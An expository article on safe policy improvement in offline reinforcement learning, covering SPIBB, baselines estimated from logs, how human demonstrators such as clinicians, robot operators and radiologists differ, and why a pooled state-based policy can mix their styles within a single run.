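# Pooling many human demonstrators into one baseline policy for safe policy improvement

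## What does it mean to promise a policy no worse than the people in the logs?

Safe policy improvement is a problem in offline reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that derives rules for sequences of decisions from a fixed record of past ones, without trying anything new. The aim is to find a new rule that, with high probability, performs at least about as well as an existing one, which matters to people who run hospitals or investment funds. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* that a manager will not usually deploy an untested rule without some assurance about how it compares with current practice. But current practice is often what a few dozen people did, each in their own way, so an analyst who wants a single rule to compare against has to reconstruct one from records of their decisions.

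### A hospital's logs as a decision process

One such record comes from the treatment of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors treat it first with the drug norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but guidelines give little advice on when. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to learn a rule for starting vasopressin. They divided each stay into hours, up to 120 of them, and described each hour by 14 changing features, such as vital signs, laboratory values and organ support, along with fixed facts such as age. In each hour the clinicians either started vasopressin or did not. Researchers call people in the clinicians' position demonstrators because the algorithm learns from their logged decisions, even though none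 of them was trying to teach it.

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, which in the study by Kalimouttou and colleagues is one patient's measurements in one hour. An action is one of the choices available in that state, here to start or not to start. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). A reward is a number attached to each step, and in this study it combined in-hospital death with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, organ-failure score and norepinephrine dose. A trajectory, or episode, is one complete run of states, actions and rewards, here one hospital stay.

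The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, usually with later rewards discounted. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The vasopressin study set γ at 0.99, so a reward 120 hours away still carried about 30% of its full weight. The study also tried a γ of 0.90, which would give a reward that far away almost no weight.

A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" refers to the strong assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there. The performance of a policy π, written ρ(π), is its average return from the starting state. Nobody knows the true transition probabilities for septic shock,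 so an analyst can only estimate them from the logs, by counting how often each state followed a given state and action.

When Kalimouttou and colleagues checked their rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals, it would have started vasopressin in 87% of them, while clinicians gave it to 31%. They compared the learned policy with average clinician behaviour, as though the staff of all 227 hospitals were one decision-maker. A formal guarantee would need the same kind of comparison, though they did not offer one. Pooling clinicians this way is common. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, a 2024 study, likewise includes a single "physicians' policy" among its benchmarks.

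### The reference and the margin

The reference policy, or baseline, is the policy the new one has to match or beat. A promise relative to a baseline is easier to keep than an absolute one, such as that fewer than a quarter of patients will die, because part of what the analyst doesn't know affects both policies alike.

Petrik and colleagues give an example with two choices in a row. At the first, the new policy takes an action known to be worth 1 point more than the reference policy's action. At the second, both policies take the same action, which may gain or lose 10 points. An analyst who compares the new policy's worst case (−9) with the reference's best case (+10) will reject the new policy. But the unknown outcome is the same for both policies, so they earn either 11 and 10 or −9 and −10, and the new policy is ahead by 1 either way. A promise about the new policy's absolute return,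 rather than its improvement over the reference, would have to allow for the full 20-point swing.

The standard criterion for safe policy improvement reads:

Pr[ ρ(new policy) ≥ ρ(reference) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ

The promise is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is no more than ζ below the reference's. The confidence parameter δ allows for bad luck in the data, since any method can go wrong on an unrepresentative batch of patients. The margin ζ is the loss the user will tolerate. With ζ at 2 points and δ at 0.05, a method can meet the guarantee and still return a policy 2 points worse than the reference, and in up to one case in twenty the policy may be worse than that. Because the criterion concerns only average return, a policy can also satisfy it while being worse for some kinds of patient, as long as others gain enough.

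"Safe" therefore has a narrow meaning. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the criterion assumes the reference is safe and does not guarantee any minimum level of actual safety in the resulting policy. If a hospital's staff habitually start a drug too late, a policy that also starts it too late still meets the criterion. Galesloot and colleagues address this problem with a separate "shield" that removes actions too likely to lead to states that someone has marked as unsafe.

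### How SPIBB keeps close to the reference

Returning the reference policy unchanged trivially satisfies the criterion. An analyst could also collect enough data about every action in every state to trust the estimated process completely, but the amount required is impractically large. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives a formula for the number of visits each state-action pair would need. For a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, returns of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, a margin of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05 require about 8.2 million visits to every pair. Human logs never cover every pair that thoroughly, in large part because people seldom take actions they believe are unwise.

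Their algorithm, known as SPIBB after the paper's title, changes the reference only where the data are plentiful. It works as follows.

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state of the logs, N(s, a), and estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from the same records.
2. Compare each count with a threshold.
3. Where the count falls below the threshold, give the action exactly the probability that it has under the reference.
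4. In each state, add up the reference's probabilities for the remaining actions, and give the whole sum to whichever of them has the highest estimated value.

The algorithm then recalculates the values under the changed policy and repeats the last two steps until nothing moves. Laroche and colleagues illustrate a single update in a state with four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Reference probability | Enough data? | New probability |
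|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best but stays at 0.2, because its high value rests on a handful of observations. Action 1 looks worst and keeps its 0.1 for the same reason. Only actions 2 and 3 compete, and action 3 takes all of their 0.7. By the current estimates, the update raises the value of the state from 2.6 to 3.0, where an algorithm that believed every estimate would go straight for action 4 and expect 4. (A variant of SPIBB may take probability away from rarely seen actions but never add to it, so that action 1 drops to zero. It did better in most of the experiments, but the proof no longer covers it.)

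Copying works because the logs already record what happens when someone acts as the reference policy did, so the proof needs the logged trajectories to come from that policy. Laroche and colleagues tested how much this requirement matters by generating the data with random moves while still copying the original reference. SPIBB still mostly worked, but it was no longer completely safe with low thresholds and 20 trajectories or fewer.

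In the main experiment on the 25-square grid, the reference scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The researchers repeated the whole procedure, from generating data to testing the result, 100,000 times. Ordinary offline learning beat the reference on average but was far below it in the worst 1% of runs, sometimes even with large datasets. The reference took some actions so rarely that the logs held only one or two instances, so a single lucky outcome could make a bad action look excellent. SPIBB, which is more cautious, stayed at or above the reference in its worst 1% of runs, except for a slight shortfall at low thresholds with only ten trajectories.

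Support for small thresholds comes more from experiments like this one than from the theorem. With a threshold of 20 visits, one of the values the researchers used, and δ = 0.05, the main error term in their bound is about 128 for this grid. No return on the grid can exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. An analyst can instead fix ζ and δ first and search for the threshold they imply, as *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes, but the data requirements then rise steeply again. According to Galesloot and colleagues, users usually just choose the threshold in practice.

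Another family of methods tests a finished candidate policy without a model of the environment. These methods rely on importance sampling, which gives more weight to the returns of logged trajectories that the candidate would produce more often than the old policy did. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a fifth of the trajectories to find a candidate and the rest to compute a lower bound on its performance. The algorithm returns the candidate if the bound exceeds a minimum set by the user, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. The method's weakness is high variance, and Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the trajectories. The method also needs every trajectory to be labelled with the policy that generated it, which is easy for a website running its own software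 but hard for a hospital ward.

### When nobody can write the reference down

SPIBB has a similar need, since it cannot copy probabilities that nobody knows. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, remark that doctors cannot be expected to supply a formula for their own behaviour. The usual remedy is to estimate the reference from the same logs. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, do so by counting:

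π̂(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of times state s occurs in the logs, and the hat marks an estimate. If clinicians encountered a state 200 times and started vasopressin in 60 of them, the estimated probability of starting it is 0.3. If a state never occurs, the formula gives all actions equal probability. Simão and colleagues prove that an improvement guarantee still holds when this estimate replaces the true baseline policy, but with a wider margin and lower confidence.

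Counting works only if states recur. With 14 measurements, hardly any two patient-hours match exactly, so an analyst has to group similar hours first. As alternatives, Simão and colleagues tried softer counts, which give partial weight to similar states, and a neural network trained to predict the logged action.

Nothing in the formula mentions who acted. Suppose that one clinician met the state 150 times and started vasopressin in 15 of them, and that a colleague met it 50 times and started in 45. One of them starts in 10% of such hours and the other in 90%, but the formula sees 60 starts in 200 hours and returns 0.3. With several demonstrators, it amounts to

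π̂(a | s) = Σᵢ [Nᵢ(s) / N(s)] × π̂ᵢ(a | s)

where i runs over the people, so that each person's habits count in proportion to how often that person was in the state. This is the pooled policy.

Simão and colleagues assume a single demonstrator earlier, when they describe how the data arise. They model every logged action as a random draw from the behaviour policy π_b(a | s), which has no index for the person or the date. An accurate description of a ward would need both. In their experiments the assumption was true by construction, because one computer-generated policy produced each dataset. The experiments therefore measure how well counting recovers a single policy, but they don't test what it recovers when twenty policies produced the data.

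Even when the logs come from a single policy, studies disagree about how much SPIBB's performance suffers when that policy must be estimated. Sharma and colleagues found that SPIBB did significantly worse with an estimated reference policy. Simão and colleagues saw little loss on small random problems, but more on a simulated helicopter task. With 3,000 recorded steps, SPIBB beat the true reference policy in 93% of runs when it was given that policy and in 58% when it used a neural network's estimate. With 10,000 steps, the figures were 99% and 97%, so the amount of data probably explains much of the disagreement.

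Sharma and colleagues avoid the estimate while learning. Their algorithm recommends an action only if the logs contain it often enough in that state and its estimated value is at least the average for the state. If no action qualifies, it returns "defer" and the clinician decides. That is attractive on a ward, but in those states the patient gets the judgement of whoever is on duty instead of a blend of everyone's.

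### Two kinds of inconsistency

The pooled figure of 0.3 combines differences between people with one person's inconsistency over time, which researchers on judgement keep apart. The scoping review *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* separates them as inter-rater and intra-rater reliability. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article on radiation oncology that borrows its terms from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, divides the variation into three kinds. Level noise occurs when, for example, one oncologist consistently outlines larger target areas than another. Pattern noise occurs when oncologists respond differently to particular kinds of tumour, and occasion noise when the same oncologist decides differently because of, for example, tiredness or lack of time.

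Differences between people need not involve any randomness. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* gives the example of two judges who each follow a different fixed rule, so their sentences vary although neither judge is inconsistent. Separating differences between people from randomness within each person takes some care. Gad, Elgazar and Laudanski (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis*, gave different providers the same two written sepsis cases, which rules out differences between patients as an explanation for differing answers. But if a provider answers each case only once, we can't know whether they would have given the same answer a week later.

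Pooling the logs by state hides the distinction. An estimated 0.3 probability of starting vasopressin in a given state could come from a ward where every clinician starts it in 30% of such hours, with no visible pattern. It could also come from a ward where some clinicians always start it, others never do, and those who always do cover 30% of the hours. Or it could come from a single clinician who changed her practice in September. The counts are identical in all three cases, and so is the reference policy that SPIBB would copy. An analyst needs to know who acted and when, or at least which decisions belong to the same trajectory, to tell the cases apart.

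## How much do real demonstrators differ from one another?

A pooled policy ignores who did what, which matters if the people on a ward act differently from one another. Researchers who can tell apart the people in their logs have often found large differences, even between people doing the same job in the same building.

Two people's records can differ for four reasons. One person may have more skill at reaching a goal they share. They may have different styles that work about equally well but mix badly. They may have different goals, as when one doctor mostly fears missing an illness and another treating healthy people. Or they may have faced different cases, and would have acted alike on the same ones. The distinction matters for a baseline because a new policy should improve on a clumsy operator, but a doctor with many deaths may just have the sickest patients. Most studies measure some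 blend of the four.

### Robot operators

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, had six people steer simulated robot arms with their smartphones. They labelled the two experienced people "better", the two adequate ones "okay" and the two inexperienced ones "worse". Each person gave 50 demonstrations of each of three single-arm tasks, and the resulting datasets are part of the robomimic collection. All six worked on the same tasks in the same simulator, so they faced largely the same cases.

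The researchers also used behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to repeat the logged actions, on each pair's 100 demonstrations. One version of the policy uses only the current situation, while another also uses recent steps. The table gives results for two tasks, moving a can into a bin and fitting a square nut over a rod.

| Task | Operators | Average steps per demonstration | Success of cloned policy, no memory | Success of cloned policy, with memory |
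|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | Better | 143 | 83% | 99% |
| Can | Okay | 181 | 72% | 95% |
| Can | Worse | 304 | 57% | 92% |
| Nut | Better | 185 | 59% | 66% |
| Nut | Okay | 265 | 27% | 45% |
| Nut | Worse | 357 | 22% | 39% |

At 20 steps a second, the inexperienced pair took about 18 seconds to place the nut and the experienced pair about 9. Unlike the step counts, the success rates measure policies trained on the demonstrations rather than the people themselves, so the two measures can disagree. On the can task, giving the policy a memory shrinks the gap between better and worse from 27 points to 7, so much of the original gap came from how hard the inexperienced pair were to copy without one. The pooled policy in SPIBB also has no memory and would probably have the same trouble.

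How much the slowness matters depends on the reward. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* that 13 of the 100 "worse" nut demonstrations overran robomimic's time limit of 25 seconds, and none of the "better" ones did. A reward for finishing in time would differ only slightly between the pairs. But if the reward comes on completion and shrinks by 1% per step, finishing at step 357 instead of step 185 reduces the reward by more than 80%. A record of success alone can also miss poor technique. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* that novices often complete a task with inefficient movements and repeated corrections.

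Guo and colleagues also calculated how many demonstrations from the "worse" pair it took to match one from the "better" pair. On the nut task, the figure was 1.55 with a 25-second limit but only 1.11 with a 100-second limit, so most of the difference on this task was slowness. On the can task the figures were 1.88 and 1.61, and extra time helped much less.

The labels conceal a good deal of variation between individuals. In a similar comparison using 40 nut demonstrations from one person at a time, one inexperienced operator needed 2.53 demonstrations to match one from the average experienced operator, and the other needed 1.41. That puts the second of them ahead of an "okay" operator, who needed 1.58. (The comparison used only three training runs per person, so the order of those two could easily change.)

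Differences in skill don't fully explain Guo and colleagues' results. Policies trained on 40 demonstrations from one of two experienced operators had about 1.8 times the odds of success of policies trained on 20 from each. Both operators were good at the task, so the loss seems to come from combining their demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds to finish, replacing half of the inexperienced pair's demonstrations with ones from experienced operators also lowered the success rate, from 52% to 47%. One plausible explanation is that operators move at different speeds in what the log records as the same situation.

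Adding people to a dataset is different from swapping them. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the 100 "worse" nut demonstrations to the 100 "better" ones, success rose from 66% to 73% for the policy with memory but fell from 59% to 47% for the one without.

Newer robot studies also find differences between operators, but it is often unclear what kind they are. *TRIP-Bag* (2026), which describes a portable system for controlling two robot arms, reports a fairly clear difference in style. Each participant brought the arms together in a different region during the same egg-splitting task, with the same surroundings and settings. But one person's region also changed from place to place, largely because the equipment stood at different heights, so circumstances can look like style. A style may also suit a human better than a robot. For example, *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*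 (2025) notes that a spoon gripped by the edge of its head may slip out of a robot's grasp.

In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different amounts of experience supervised a robot hanging up mugs and took over when they thought it necessary. Their interventions made up 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the first round. The second operator may have taken longer to correct problems or may have been quicker to step in. Practice also complicates such comparisons. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026), six operators went from about 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 within five to seven weeks.

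### Why raw outcomes do not measure skill

A laboratory can give everyone the same nut and rod, but a hospital can't give every doctor the same patient. Suppose that a senior and a junior doctor each treat 100 people:

| Doctor | Severe cases | Deaths among severe cases | Mild cases | Deaths among mild cases | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 1 (5%) | 25 |
| Junior | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 8 (10%) | 16 |

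The senior doctor does better with both kinds of patient but loses nine more patients overall than the junior doctor. An algorithm that ranked demonstrators by average logged return would put the junior doctor first.

To see where the nine deaths come from, write dᵢ(s) for the share of person i's trajectories that start in state s, and Vᵢ(s) for that person's average outcome from there. The raw gap between persons i and j is then

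Σₛ dᵢ(s) [Vᵢ(s) − Vⱼ(s)] + Σₛ [dᵢ(s) − dⱼ(s)] Vⱼ(s)

The first sum compares the two people on person i's cases. The second is the difference the cases would make if person j handled all of them. When i is the senior doctor and the outcome is deaths per 100 patients, the first sum is −9, because the senior doctor saves nine patients whom the junior would have lost. The second is +18, because the senior doctor's cases are harder.

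In real comparisons, it is often unclear whether demonstrators behave differently or face different cases. *Variations in Opioid Prescribing Behavior by Physician Training* (Leventhal, Nathanson and Landry, 2019) covers a year of visits to one hospital's emergency department. When trainees from other specialties prescribed opioids, they typically prescribed the equivalent of 108 milligrams of morphine, compared with 90 for fully qualified emergency doctors. The trainees may have been less careful, or they may have seen patients in more pain. Patients weren't randomly assigned to doctors, so the figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

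### Doctors with comparable patients

One remedy is to look for places where something close to chance decides who treats whom. The doctors' mixes of cases are then roughly equal, and the second sum is close to zero. Emergency departments are a good candidate, because patients there don't choose their doctor and the law requires doctors to treat everyone. (Economists also use such assignments to estimate the effects of the treatments themselves.)

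Van Parys (2016), in *Variation in Physician Practice Styles within and across Emergency Departments*, studied 3,201 doctors and 8.5 million visits for minor injuries in Florida. She compared doctors within the same department, adjusting for shift, day of the week, season and patient characteristics. A doctor at the 75th percentile of spending spent 20% more than one at the 25th, even though sprains and cuts leave relatively little room for disagreement.

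Despite that spread, individual doctors explain little of the variation in costs between visits. The patient, the hospital and the timing together accounted for about 17% of that variation, and adding the doctor's identity raised this to about 20%. Doctors with under two years' experience spent 4.5% more per visit than those with over six, but their patients had no fewer return visits. Van Parys attributes the difference in spending to high-spending doctors leaving emergency work or moving to more expensive departments, not to individual doctors spending less as they gain experience.

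Deciding whether to admit a patient to hospital has higher stakes. *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality* (Coussens and Ly, 2024) examined this decision for patients with chest pain, shortness of breath or abdominal pain at US veterans' hospitals. The records covered 2,098 doctors and 2.1 million visits, according to HealthDay's *Admission Rates Vary Greatly by Emergency Department Physicians* (2025), and patients' earlier health was similar across doctors. Medical Economics (2024) reports that a doctor at the 90th percentile of admission rates was nearly twice as likely to admit a patient as one at the 10th.

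Chance alone could produce a gap that large if each doctor saw few patients. The overall admission rate was 41%. If every doctor had exactly that rate and saw 25 patients, chance would put the 10th percentile at about 28% and the 90th at about 54%, which is also nearly a factor of two. With about 1,000 patients per doctor, the average in this study, those percentiles would be about 39% and 43%. The difference between doctors at the veterans' hospitals is therefore real, but an analyst with only a few dozen trajectories per person could easily mistake noise for a real difference.

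Coussens and Ly found no correlation between a doctor's admission rate and patients' later deaths, which suggests that the doctors differed more in style or goals than in skill. But a similar pattern can arise when less skilled doctors protect themselves by being cautious, so it doesn't prove that the doctors were equally skilled.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, tried to separate skill from goals among radiologists looking for pneumonia, again with nearly random assignment. They compared how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia with how often they missed it. Suppose two equally skilled radiologists each see 100 patients, 10 of whom have pneumonia. The more cautious one might diagnose 20 patients and miss 1 case, while the other diagnoses 10 and misses 3. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more patients would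 miss fewer cases.

The real radiologists showed the opposite pattern. In the seminar abstract *Selection with Skills*, Chan reports that those who diagnosed more people also had a higher rate of missed cases among the patients they cleared. Differences in caution alone can't produce that pattern, so some radiologists must have been worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

Health Imaging reports on an analysis of 4.67 million chest X-rays in which researchers estimated that skill accounted for 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in missed ones. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains that radiologists seem to regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm, so those who find it harder to tell who is ill diagnose more people to be safe. A high diagnosis rate may therefore be a sensible response to limited skill, and telling such a radiologist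 to diagnose fewer people could lead to more missed cases.

### Logs that leave out the person

All of these comparisons depend on knowing who acted. Florida's emergency data include doctors' licence numbers, but omit the emergency doctor's identity when the patient is admitted to hospital. Van Parys explains that the time of the visit doesn't reliably identify the doctor, because several usually work at once. She chose to study minor injuries partly because only 1% of those patients were admitted, compared with 21% of other emergency patients. Differences between doctors are therefore hardest to check for the sickest patients, where they probably matter most.

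Robot logs can also omit the demonstrator's identity. *Open TeleDex* (2025), which presents a system for recording demonstrations with robotic hands, prints the metadata of a sample episode. The metadata cover the task, session, robot, cameras and video compression, but not the operator. The session label includes a date and time, so a laboratory that kept its shift schedule might still be able to identify the operator.

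Some datasets identify each demonstrator's group but not the individual. For each of four real-world tasks, *RoboDrop* (2026) uses 80 demonstrations by proficient operators and 20 by non-experts. Group labels let us compare average quality between groups, but they can hide large differences within a group, such as those between robomimic's two "worse" operators.

There is less evidence about driving. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites drivers of electric vehicles as an example of people with widely varying skill, but its experiments use standard control benchmarks, with expertise levels from 0.1 to 0.9 in one setting. The method estimates each demonstrator's skill by training a classifier to predict who produced each state-action pair, so it needs an identifier for every demonstrator, though not a name. It models each person's behavior as a mixture of one optimal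 and one suboptimal policy, in proportions that vary from person to person. This mixture can represent differences in skill, but not the difference between two equally good operators who work at different speeds, or between two radiologists who disagree about how bad a false alarm is.

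## Does the pooled policy behave like any of the demonstrators?

The pooled policy usually doesn't behave like any one demonstrator over a whole trajectory, even if every action it takes is one that somebody logged. Running it is equivalent to drawing a demonstrator at random at every step, with each demonstrator's probability equal to their share of the visits to the current state, and letting them choose one action. In the demonstrator mixture, by contrast, one demonstrator drawn at random acts for the whole trajectory, which is usually closer to how people produced the logs.

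*InfoGAIL* (2017), a method for imitating varied demonstrations, assumes data of the second kind, in which a hidden code selects one policy at the start and that policy generates the trajectory. The code doesn't have to represent a person, since the same person may drive aggressively on one trip and cautiously on the next.

### Two drivers and a row of obstacles

Suppose that driver A passes every obstacle on the left and driver B passes every obstacle on the right. Both return to the middle of the road between obstacles, and both make the same number of runs. The state includes the car's position but not the side it chose earlier. Half of the logged passes at each obstacle are on the left, so the pooled policy goes left with probability 0.5 every time.

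In a run with H obstacles, the pooled policy keeps left throughout with probability 2^(−H) and right throughout with the same probability, so it stays on one side for the whole run with probability 2^(1−H).

| Obstacles in a run | Drivers' runs that keep to one side | Pooled policy's runs that keep to one side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.2% |

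With five obstacles, 15 out of 16 runs weave from side to side, which neither driver ever did. This problem doesn't arise when there is only one obstacle, because there is no other choice to be inconsistent with.

Even when one driver dominates the logs, the pooled policy often mixes the drivers' styles within a run. If A made 90% of the runs, the pooled policy would keep to one side in 0.9^5 + 0.1^5, or about 59%, of five-obstacle runs, and that side would almost always be A's. It would keep to B's side throughout only once in 100,000 runs, although B made a tenth of the logged runs.

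No other choice of probabilities would fix this. *Games in Extensive Form*, a set of New York University lecture notes, contains the same problem, with two choices and a player who forgets the first. If the policy goes left with probability p at the first obstacle and q at the second, it avoids weaving only if p(1 − q) and (1 − p)q are both zero. This requires p and q to be both 1 or both 0, so the policy can copy only one of the drivers. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) gives the general reason. When one of several policies runs for a whole trajectory, its actions remain related even after we know the states, and a policy that looks only at the current state can't reproduce that relation.

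Weaving may be harmless. If it is dangerous, perhaps because the obstacles stand close together, the danger depends on which side the policy took earlier, so the state already lacks information that the Markov assumption requires. Individual runs can also look wrong while the average return stays the same.

The same pooled policy would be exactly right for a single driver who tossed a coin at every obstacle to choose a side, because that driver's runs would weave too. An analyst can tell the two situations apart from how often the logged runs change sides.

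### Letting past actions reveal who is acting

The state can also include the side of the previous pass. The logs still show an even split at the first obstacle, but every later pass is on the same side as the one before it. Counting therefore gives probabilities of 1 and 0 after the first obstacle, so the policy keeps to whichever side it started on. Half of its runs go left throughout and half go right throughout, as in the logs, and this doesn't require recording the drivers' names. However, five obstacles now require nine states instead of five, and eight of the nine have only half as much data, which leaves SPIBB less room to improve on the reference.

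Remembering one pass is sufficient here because the drivers never vary. Suppose instead that A goes left 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The earlier passes then give evidence about who is driving, without settling it:

| Passes so far | Probability that A is driving | Probability that the next pass is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Left, left | 0.99 | 0.89 |
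| Left, right | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A policy that remembered only the latest pass would go left with probability 0.18 after any right pass. After a left pass and then a right pass, the correct probability of going left is 0.50, because the two passes cancel out as evidence.

The calculation in the table works for any number of demonstrators. Let h be the history so far, ending in the current state s, and let wᵢ be the share of trajectories that person i produced. The policy that reproduces the mixture is

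π(a | h) = Σᵢ P(i | h) × πᵢ(a | s)

where

P(i | h) = wᵢ Lᵢ(h) / Σⱼ wⱼ Lⱼ(h)

and Lᵢ(h) is the product of the probabilities that person i would have given to each action taken so far. P(i | h) is the posterior probability that person i is acting, meaning the probability after taking the evidence into account. The transition probabilities don't appear, because they are the same whoever acts and so cancel out. If people face different cases, as the senior and junior doctors did, wᵢ has to be person i's share of the trajectories that began in the same starting state.

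To show why the match is exact, we write W(h) for the sum in the denominator. The policy's probability of its next action is W after that action divided by W before it. When we multiply these fractions along a run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the last W divided by the first. The first W is 1, and the last is the mixture's probability of producing that sequence of actions in those states.

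The pooled policy has the same form, but its weights are P(i | s), person i's share of the visits to the current state s. It therefore doesn't use what earlier actions revealed about the demonstrator.

This is an instance of a theorem that Harold Kuhn proved in 1953. It relates two ways of acting randomly, which Main and Randour (2022) explain in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*. A player with a mixed strategy randomly picks a complete plan at the start and follows it, while a player with a behaviour strategy chooses randomly at each step. Kuhn proved that every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy with the same distribution of outcomes, provided that the player has perfect recall, which means never forgetting what they knew or did. A state that omits the earlier side violates that condition.

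A worked example in *Game Theory* (2015), an open-access textbook, shows the same updating. A player draws one of 12 equally likely plans, 3 of which include e as the second move. The player reaches the second move only after opening with b. Seven of the plans open with b, and 2 of those 7 include e, so the equivalent behaviour strategy plays e with probability 2/7 rather than 1/4.

Perfect recall is a demanding condition, and Main and Randour show that the equivalence fails if strategies have only finite memory. To reproduce the mixture of inconsistent drivers exactly, for example, a policy has to track the number of left passes minus the number of right passes, which has no upper limit on an endless road. In practice trajectories end, and three or four passes in a row on one side are nearly conclusive, so a policy with a short memory comes close.

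Such a policy is harder to estimate from data than to write down. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) note in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that estimates based on full histories suffer from the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the number of cases as each is described in more detail. A run past 20 obstacles has 20 positions at which to choose but over a million possible histories, most of which would never appear in a realistic log. An analyst needs a compact summary of the past, such as the difference between the numbers of left and right passes, or a neural network that learns its own summary. This may be why the inexperienced operators' nut demonstrations helped only the robomimic policy with memory, although memory can also help for reasons unrelated to who is acting.

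For the transition probabilities to cancel, the demonstrators must also have known nothing relevant that the log omits. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example where this condition fails. An expert who has been told which of two boxes holds a prize always opens the right one. A model trained on the choices and results, but not the tip, learns that each box is chosen half the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random and treats that pick as the expert's, it will predict a prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half. In the obstacle example, by contrast, a left pass is evidence only of a driver's habit, so a policy can safely use its own earlier passes to decide the next one.

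### Runs of the wrong length

Pooling by state can distort the behaviour of even a single demonstrator who does the same thing in every run. In the 2022 paper, Laroche and colleagues give an example of a process with one state and two actions, one that continues the run and one that ends it. The demonstrator continues exactly n times and then stops, so every run has n + 1 actions.

Suppose that the nurses on a ward all leave a drip in place at nine hourly checks and remove it at the tenth, and that the state doesn't include the hour. One logged action in ten is a removal, so without discounting, the pooled policy removes the drip with probability 0.1 at every check. The number of checks until removal therefore follows a geometric distribution. About 61% of patients under the pooled policy have the drip removed before the tenth check, 4% at the tenth, and 35% later. Removal is most common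 at the first check, and 12% of patients still have the drip after twenty checks.

The average is still ten checks, but hardly any patient gets the treatment that every nurse gave. The state doesn't include the time, so adding the hour would fix the problem, just as adding the earlier side did for the drivers.

Laroche and colleagues also prove that any run the original demonstrators could produce remains possible under the corresponding state-based policy. Pooling therefore adds runs without ruling any out, but it can greatly change their probabilities. With five obstacles and equally many runs by each driver, the all-left run has probability 1/2 under the mixture and 1/32 under the pooled policy. This discrepancy carries over into any importance weight calculated from the pooled probabilities.

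### Averaging steering angles

So far, a demonstrator has taken each individual action, and only the sequences have been new. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a single action can also be new. Researchers often train a network to predict the logged action by minimising the squared error, and predicting the mean minimises it. If A steers 20 degrees left and B steers 20 degrees right equally often, the mean is zero and the car drives straight into the obstacle. If A made 90% of the runs, the mean would be 16 degrees left, and the car might clip the obstacle.

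*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) reports this failure with a robot that had to push a block past an obstacle. Half of the 100 demonstrations went left and half went right, and standard behavioural cloning learned to push the block forward, towards the obstacle. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a similar example without an obstacle, in which some people grasp a cup by the handle and others by the rim, and an average of the two grasps can miss both.

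A multimodal model avoids averaging by representing several peaks, or modes, in the distribution of actions and sampling from one of them. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) compared several models on three stretches of road where a car might swerve towards a side road. The swerve rate was 89% for a regression model and 33% for a mixture density network, which predicts a weighted set of peaks. Each model made only nine passes, and slight swerves counted as half. The multimodal models didn't need fewer human interventions over the whole route, apparently because few places on it offered a real choice.

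How often averaging matters is therefore an empirical question. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found only limited multimodality in standard simulated robot benchmarks, where ordinary regression remained competitive. A dataset with several contributors doesn't necessarily contain conflicting strategies.

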